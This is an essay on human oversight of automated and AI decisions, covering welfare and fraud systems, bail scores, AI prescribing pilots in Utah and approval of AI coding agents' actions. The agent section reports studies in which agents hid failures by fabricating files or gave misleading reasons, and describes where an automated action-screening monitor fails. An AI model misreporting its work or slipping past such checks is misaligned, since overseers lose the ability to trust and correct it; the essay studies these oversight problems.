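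For yes-or-no decisions, an agency can check the condition more simply by investigating a sample of overrides. Review reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right, so the agency doesn't need to know how accurate its software is. The reviewer in the example overturned 340 recommendations and was right about 150 of them, or 44%, so review increased errors. Some regulators' guidance comes close to requiring reviewers to overrule the software sometimes, but such a rule doesn't address whether the overrides are right.

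The condition also treats all errors as equally serious. If each of the 10,000 recommendations was to suspend a household's benefits, the reviewer would prevent 150 wrongful suspensions but let 190 overpayments continue. That is worthwhile if a wrongful suspension is more than about 1.3 times as bad as an overpayment, and most people would probably think it is. Agencies rarely publish all these numbers, so most studies can test only part of the condition.

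### Allegheny County's faulty scores

Some of the best field evidence for human review comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later be removed from home or reported again. If the risk of removal is very high, the tool displays a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

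The county later discovered that the tool had been reading some records as zero and displaying wrong scores. It would have been unethical to introduce such errors deliberately in real child abuse reports, so the fault provided a rare natural test. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

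Workers investigated 66% of the reports with a mandatory flag, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. After investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The workers had evidently noticed real problems that the displayed score did not reflect.

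Workers gave the tool's scores some weight. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after August 2016, but after that date workers chose more of the high-scoring ones. The share of investigations that led to a new offer of services rose from 18% to 21%.

Workers overrode 43% of the mistaken flags and a little under 34% of the correct ones. The difference is modest, and they still followed most of the mistaken flags. If every override of a correct flag had been a mistake, review would have reduced errors only when more than about two in five flags were wrong. But a worker may have good reasons not to investigate a high-scoring family, such as a recent investigation. The study therefore shows that workers could partly tell good scores from bad ones, but not whether their overrides reduced the total number of wrong decisions.

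De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the call, which the tool had not used, and they could open the original records and see the correct entries. They had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed. The county will lose that last advantage as it hires people who have always worked with a score, unless it trains them to work without one.

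### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide some cases alone and sent others to staff, which allows a rough comparison. Its system, MiDAS, searched for possible benefit fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency later re-examined the fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

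| | Software decided alone | Software began the case and an investigator took it up |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings re-examined | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

Many accounts of MiDAS give an error rate of 93%. That figure applies to decisions the software made alone. It comes from an early stage of the review, when the agency had re-examined 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). The later figure of 85% covers far more cases.

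Findings that involved an investigator were wrong about half as often, but human review may not explain the difference. The agency did not assign cases at random, and those it referred to investigators may have differed from the rest. The review also covered only people whom the agency had found guilty of fraud, so the table omits anyone the investigators cleared, whether innocent or guilty. If they cleared many innocent people, they did more good than the table suggests.

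In most of the reversed cases, according to the agency, people had received benefits they did not qualify for but had not meant to commit fraud. A person might be expected to judge whether somebody lied or misunderstood a form better than a program that compares wage records.

Even so, a 44% reversal rate is very high for decisions in which staff took part, and an interim report explains much of it. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 14,454 of these cases, of which the agency had reversed 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged the person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in January and was out of work in February and March would appear to have earned $2,000 each month, and so to have hidden income while claiming benefits.

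Even a conscientious investigator will repeat the software's mistake when applying the same averaging rule to the same wage records. The cases that staff could correct were often those in which they learned something new. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and obtained new information.

Michigan stopped letting software decide fraud cases alone in August 2015. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and that they waited nearly nine years to receive a $20 million settlement.

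### Robodebt

Australia automated a similar averaging method on a much larger scale. Its welfare agency, Centrelink, calculates benefits from what people earn each fortnight, but the tax office's records give their income for the year. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and owe money back.

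In *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper from the office of Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, Meers, Durvasula and colleagues compare the old process with the new. Until 2016 a compliance officer handled every case, asking the person for payslips and, if necessary, using legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Guidelines allowed the officer to average the person's income only after trying every other way to find out the real amount. The new system left people to find their own payslips, some several years old, and averaged their income automatically if they did not supply the information. Many had moved and never received the letter asking for it.

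Officers had managed about 20,000 cases a year. The new system, which the press called Robodebt, sent about 20,000 letters a week.

A royal commission later concluded that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during this phase, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun says the report's key message is that "there should have been a human in the loop."

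That message is incomplete, because the government removed the officer and stopped collecting payslips at the same time. Officers had protected people mainly by getting the right figures, and an officer who merely signed off averaged incomes would have protected hardly anyone. The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation shows how easily a checker can miss faulty information. The Ombudsman was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information the agency had, since the method of calculation had not changed.

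The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear route to review and published rules that independent experts could examine. It also suggested a body with the power to audit automated systems for fairness and technical faults. It did not recommend involving a person in every automated decision.

Because the officers took time over each case, they also unintentionally limited how many people a bad method could harm before somebody noticed. Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people. In June 2026 a court approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 of them, which brought the cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

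### Judges who overrule risk scores

American judges have far more freedom than caseworkers to reject software's recommendations. Many courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a crime if released before trial. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites studies from several places in which judges frequently detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. In some of those studies, judges were also harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

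It is hard to tell from such studies how often the judges were wrong, because when a judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court. In 2023 the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang published a way of estimating the accuracy of bail decisions despite this gap. They found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges made overrides that were no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of relevant information it did not have.

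A randomised study in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced results more favourable to judges. The court showed judges a risk score and recommendation in randomly chosen cases. This did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail, but the researchers estimated that following the algorithm without a judge would have made them worse. The two studies covered different algorithms and courts, and a policy based on the average judge would be wrong for at least one of those courts. To know whether its own overrides help, a court has to measure the results for each judge.

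### Recruiters, lenders and doctors

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers catch discrimination, which they are also supposed to do. It asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some participants had a system designed to be fair, and others had one that discriminated. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions showed less gender bias with the fair system, though participants' own prejudices still affected what they decided.

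In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. Discrimination is also hard to see one case at a time. A recruiter may find a single woman's rejection reasonable. An analyst who compares a thousand rejections can see that women do worse than men with the same qualifications. This is a good reason to have someone who sees the overall pattern check for bias.

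Experiments on doctors have mostly tested the effect of plainly wrong advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed six written cases with advice available from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

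The trial cannot show whether the AI helps doctors overall, because it had no group working without AI and real advice would rarely be wrong as often as half the time. It also cannot show how much the course helped, because everyone took it. It does show that trained doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice, which matters because both Article 26 and the Colorado law rely on training.

Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In a German study of mammograms published in 2023, 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, both beginners and very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, beginners were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. Hospitals that give beginners AI from their first day may find it harder to train such experienced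 radiologists.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This percentage does not show whether the assistance raised or lowered the total number of errors. Linda Skitka's students gave more correct responses overall with their computer aid, even though they followed its mistakes.

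### The pooled experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' g.

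People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

One set of experiments in their data shows the contrast. The researchers kept the screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

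| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, also cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. This supports Bainbridge's 1983 complaint about asking people to check a computer that engineers had installed because it did the job better than people.

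The right comparison depends on what an agency uses now. An agency that relies on unaided caseworkers would probably gain by giving them software. The hotel review result is more relevant to one that already uses accurate software and is thinking of adding a reviewer. In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the arrangement most oversight laws are written for. Displaying an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. They showed a small gain, but with so few results it could easily be chance.

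The experiments also mostly measured accuracy. Many used paid online participants who had nothing at stake and could not telephone a claimant or open a second file. Laboratory reviewers usually work from the same information as the machine, while the Allegheny workers did well largely because they had more.

#### Older software and current models

Much of this evidence concerns software far simpler than the AI of 2026. The Allegheny tool and the American bail scores are statistical models, while MiDAS and Robodebt compared wage records. The 2024 analysis stops in June 2023, and the model in the Pakistani trial dates from 2024.

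Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and by 26 October 2026 had results from 420 papers. Similarly, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experimenters did not test the AI alone.

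Unlike in the earlier analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Both findings come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the experiments may explain them. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked only small samples of their agents' work by hand.

The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take months or years to appear, so many of the models it covers are already out of date. The old results may still be relevant to better models. In the formula, a lower p makes it harder for a reviewer to do more good than harm. The few errors that remain may also be harder to spot, though a reviewer who can get information the model did not have would still have an advantage.

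### Green's case for institutional review

Green surveyed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require that a person keep discretion, and some require the person's involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that under all three approaches, people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by letting agencies defend a bad algorithm on the grounds that a person checks it.

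In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores in sentencing, and upheld the sentence in the case because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough for that purpose, and telling judges to be careful with it does not improve it.

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable, since some uses, such as facial recognition by police, may be unjust even when the algorithm is accurate. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm.

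| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is less trustworthy** | Mainly or only people decide, with help from the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| **Algorithm is trustworthy** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with help from the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

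An agency that wanted people to work with an algorithm would have to test how they perform together, first with members of the public and then with its own staff. It would publish the results, and could not use the algorithm until a public review had approved it. Afterwards it would keep monitoring, for instance by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another.

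The imaginary benefits office could use this procedure to separate two jobs that its software now combines. Comparing a claim with a payroll record needs little discretion, so reliable software could do it with little supervision. Deciding whether a mother had a good reason for missing a deadline needs a great deal of discretion, so the office should leave that to a caseworker.

The first flaw Green identifies is somewhat overstated. Green mentions the Allegheny result but treats it as an exception, and the bird experiments show that people can improve on good software in the right conditions. The proposal does not depend on the stronger claim, because an agency whose reviewers do help would pass the test. The larger difficulty is that a small town may not be able to afford two rounds of experiments before buying a program, and few members of the public will turn up to review one. A state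 or national body could test a product once for many agencies, although each agency would still have to check how its own staff used it.

Green also identifies designs worth testing, such as having reviewers record a preliminary decision before they see the software's answer. This has improved results in some experiments. Colorado's first draft standard would have counted such a record in a company's favour.

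### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof and colleagues trace the problem to what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after the Fitts list. Lawmakers notice that algorithms are bad at something people do well, such as handling unusual cases, so they add a person and expect the strengths of both. They overlook how the person and the software change each other's performance, so the combination may have the weaknesses of both.

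Their remedy is to decide what role the person should play and then regulate the whole system so that the person can play it. They list nine roles, and the last column of the table applies each to the benefits office.

| Role | What the person is there to do | What the benefits office could check |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias and cases that the software does not fit | Whether more than half of the overrides are right |
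| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Whether staff can issue payments by hand in a drill |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | Whether the letter contains the caseworker's actual reasons |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person with respect | Whether claimants felt that somebody listened |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Whether that person had the power to change it |
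| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something, or represent human values | Whether the person does anything else |
| Friction | Slow the process down | How many households a faulty rule could reach in a week |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | Whether the job is worth doing |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Whether claimants can reach someone who understands it |

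These roles can conflict. A caseworker who provides friction by spending an hour on each file cannot also respond quickly to claimants. Someone hired mainly as a stand-in may have neither the training nor the time to correct errors. If a law requires a human in the loop without specifying the role, the agency can choose the cheapest one and still claim the benefits of the others.

Crootof and colleagues point out that regulators of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices already consider the equipment, training and organisation as well as the individual operator. The American nuclear rules on assigning tasks are an example of what this can involve, but a company can easily satisfy them on paper.

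### Who takes the blame

The accountability role is the easiest to abuse. When an automated system fails, the person nearest it can take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In 2016 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island, who took much of the public blame for an accident that the control room's design had helped cause.

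In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators criticised Vasquez's inattention, but also Uber's poor safety culture and its failure to guard against complacency in people who supervise automation. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

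In an example from Green, Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his face to another person's. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the investigation, and the chief said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, although its leaders had chosen to use the system and the chief had acknowledged elsewhere that it was wrong about 96% of the time if used by itself.

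The officers did investigate badly, and Vasquez was not watching the road, but Elish's argument does not require the person to be blameless. A company can predict such lapses from decades of experiments, design a job that makes them likely, and then treat each one as a personal failing. If overseers are to share responsibility fairly, the law also has to apply to whoever set their workload and chose the system.

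### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Someone who wants human decision-makers for reasons of dignity could accept all of this evidence and still want them. In the example with 10,000 recommendations, human review added 40 errors. A society might accept those errors in return for decisions that somebody can explain, answer for and change.

Whether keeping a person in the loop brings any benefit depends on what that person does. If an official had no power to decide otherwise, holding them accountable only creates another crumple zone, someone who takes the blame. People's wish to be heard and to contest the result, like the rejected jobseeker's, is a much stronger reason for a hearing or an appeal than for a hidden check before the decision is issued.

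Letting people contest a decision can also make it more accurate, because they know things about their own lives that no database contains. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative law judges reversed or modified the unemployment agency's decision in 41% of all cases, and the agency noted that hearings often brought out facts it had not seen. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the decisions that nobody appealed may have been wrong less often.

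But appeals help only the people who file them. During the MiDAS years, 4,955 fraud cases were resolved on appeal. Another 62,784 were never appealed, and when the agency later reviewed them, it reversed about 70%.

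## Reducing human approval in stages: AI prescribing and AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Michigan let its software decide fraud cases alone and learned only years later how often it had been wrong. A more cautious approach is to require human approval for every decision at first, then reduce it as evidence of the software's reliability builds up. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. Companies that make AI agents are reducing human approval much faster.

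### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults in Utah without an office visit. The system uses facial photographs and clinical information to choose from a fixed set of creams and other skin treatments. It cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne. The service costs from $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how the physician's role shrinks in three stages.

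| Stage | What the physician does | The physician's position |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before it goes to the patient | In the loop |
| Second stage, covering 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them | On the loop, but after the fact |
| Later patients | Reviews a sample each week | On the loop for the system as a whole, out of the loop for most prescriptions |

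The biggest change comes after the 100th patient. Until then, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. Afterwards, the patient may have collected the cream before the physician first sees the file. The physician can still tell the patient to stop using it, which is often enough for a cream that irritates the skin. In the last stage, physicians never see most prescriptions. The fixed set of treatments, a form of anticipatory oversight, probably protects those patients more than the weekly review does.

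Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. This figure doesn't show who was right when they disagreed. Automation bias may also have raised it if the clinicians saw each recommendation before deciding for themselves. The pilot's first stage would produce better evidence if the physician recorded a choice before seeing the system's recommendation.

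One of the physicians overseeing the pilot is also Nolla's chief medical adviser, who may find it awkward to report that the product is failing. The state has brought outside evaluators into its programme (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the system's output, which makes it harder to leave the reviewing physician with all the blame. However, the agreement cannot waive federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal permission.

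Utah had already met resistance to an earlier pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Reviewers who check the records later could easily miss this, because each renewal may look correct. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". Utah approved three more pilots in October, including Nolla's.

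### What a sample can reveal

Suppose 1% of the system's prescriptions are wrong and the physician recognises every wrong one. If the physician reviews n prescriptions at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The sample sizes below are illustrative.

| Prescriptions reviewed | Chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
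| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99% |

With one prescription per patient, the system would therefore complete the first stage of the pilot without an error more than a third of the time. Even a system that was wrong 3% of the time would make no errors in 100 prescriptions about once in 20 attempts, so a clean record on 100 patients is weak evidence for removing the physician's approval.

The weekly sample could be slow to reveal a problem. In the Doctronic pilot, reviewers eventually check a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If Nolla's physician did the same and the system issued 200 prescriptions a week, the physician would review 20 a week. After 15 weeks, the system would have issued 3,000 prescriptions and the physician would have reviewed 300. If about 1% of prescriptions were wrong, there would be about 30 wrong ones by then, and the physician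 would have seen about three of them.

Reviewers also miss errors. If the physician noticed only half of them, reviewing 300 prescriptions would reveal a problem 78% of the time instead of 95%. But one error does not prove that the system is bad, since a system that was wrong only once in 1,000 prescriptions would still make at least one error in a sample of 300 about a quarter of the time. The state therefore needs to decide in advance how many errors, and how serious, would bring back the requirement for physician approval. A major software update should probably restart the count too, since 100 good prescriptions from the old version are poor evidence about the new one.

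### Approving every step an agent takes

A prescription is one decision, but an agent may take hundreds of actions to complete one task. Suppose the imaginary benefits office asks an agent to sort out 50 flagged claims. The agent opens records, emails employers, corrects entries and drafts letters, taking 400 actions in 20 minutes. A caseworker who checked every action at that pace would have three seconds for each. Checking each for 30 seconds would take more than three hours, and the caseworker might have settled many of the claims by hand in that time.

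Each action is also hard to judge on its own. Deleting a record as a duplicate is harmless if it is one, but the caseworker may have only the agent's claim that it is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or hid failures by fabricating files. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary cannot detect this and needs a separate record of what the agent did.

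The best published figures on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for agents that write and run software. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's requests for permission. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. They seem to engage more when they have a real choice, although they may also reject a plan over taste.

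Anthropic tested human vigilance more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. Partway through, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. A separate AI model that screens each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

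The automated check missed only six commands that a tester caught. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89% to 89.6%, but it would have interrupted someone at every step.

These figures come from the company that makes the product, which has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files might do better. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check missed 17%. In most of those cases, it detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. The check does not read the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision.

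In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. The user is now out of the loop for most actions, but regains control if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This resembles adaptive allocation, triggered by signs of trouble. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

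### Does oversight wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that this problem will grow because "oversight degrades the overseer." The paper connects existing research and reports no new experiment. They reason that an agent's user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. Repeated requests for approval tire the user, who starts granting them without reading. The user's own skill also fades, as Bainbridge warned in 1983.

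The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training will reward such plans, making it even easier to approve without thinking. This is plausible, but the paper does not demonstrate it in a working product.

The evidence for tiredness is stronger than the evidence for lost skill. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, and a break might fix that. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for longer-term decline partly on users' own reports and on early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither kind of evidence shows that experienced supervisors of agents lose the ability to catch errors.

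They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, so users have to follow its plan as it unfolds. This explains why agents are harder to supervise, but not why people could never learn to supervise them.

#### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) is a field study of eight tutors who did such work for a whole term on a university statistics course in Germany. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five anonymous conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. Like the physician in Utah's last stage, the tutors saw a selection of cases after the fact. The researchers observed twelve weekly meetings,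 held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

The tutors found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they worked. But they found the task repetitive, and one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They felt cut off from the students and could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

In the ninth week the researchers changed the screen so that tutors could choose which conversations to review, save them for later, share them with one another, get feedback on their comments and message students. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to change the assistant's instructions, so that its explanations were shorter and its hints revealed less.

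Tutors particularly liked choosing conversations and sharing them. All but one reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards, and the other reported no change. But they doubted that their comments mattered, since the assistant had changed only once in response. They also disagreed about what a good answer looked like. Faas and colleagues argue that a better screen cannot settle this, because somebody has to decide what the assistant should do.

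The study included only eight people at one university, who used the new screen for about three weeks. The researchers changed the screen and the assistant at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. They also studied how the work felt but did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. Even so, an employer can easily act on the main complaint by telling reviewers what happened after they reported a problem.

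Reviewers may find it no more satisfying to check everything. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this frustrating and ineffective.

### What could replace constant approval

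One option is to restrict the agent's permissions before it starts work. The benefits office could let its agent read records and draft letters but give it no access to the payment system, so that no tired caseworker could approve a wrongful suspension by mistake. The agent would be less useful, because somebody would still have to make the payments. The best objection is that nobody can list every harmful combination of permitted actions in advance. An agent allowed to correct addresses could send a family's letters to the wrong home even if it had no access to payments. Users also loosen limits that get in their way. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

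The office could instead require approval only for actions that are consequential or hard to reverse. A caseworker who decides on five suspensions a day can read all five files. This causes some delay, and somebody has to sort the actions. The strongest objection is that if software does the sorting, it also determines what the caseworker never sees. Fewer requests may not be enough, since Anthropic's testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session. Besides more time, the caseworker needs the original records and a reason to doubt the agent.

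Sampling finished work takes much less attention and can reveal patterns that no single case shows. But it finds errors only after the harm is done, and it is likely to miss rare disasters. If one action in 10,000 is catastrophic, a random sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including one. Sampling therefore suits work such as prescribing acne cream or drafting letters better than actions such as deleting a database. An office can improve it by checking risky cases more often and by planting known errors to see whether its reviewers still notice them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are also a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge staff.

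None of these three measures keeps people able to do the work themselves. A company could have a reviewer for every change to its software and still lose the people who understand it. To maintain skills, Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI and rotating staff between assisted and unassisted work. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, which also treats human oversight and maintaining staff skills as separate matters.

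Practice takes time that automation was supposed to save. It is also hard to justify to claimants if the machine makes fewer mistakes, because they shouldn't get worse decisions so that caseworkers can stay in practice. The office's weekly blind assessments avoid this problem if somebody compares the caseworker's answer with the machine's before anyone acts, but that means assessing those claims twice.

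The problem may be harder in medicine. Nolla hopes its system will handle routine cases so that dermatologists can focus on complex ones, such as patients at risk of skin cancer. Experienced dermatologists might welcome that, but beginners would lose practice, as beginners in radiology may.
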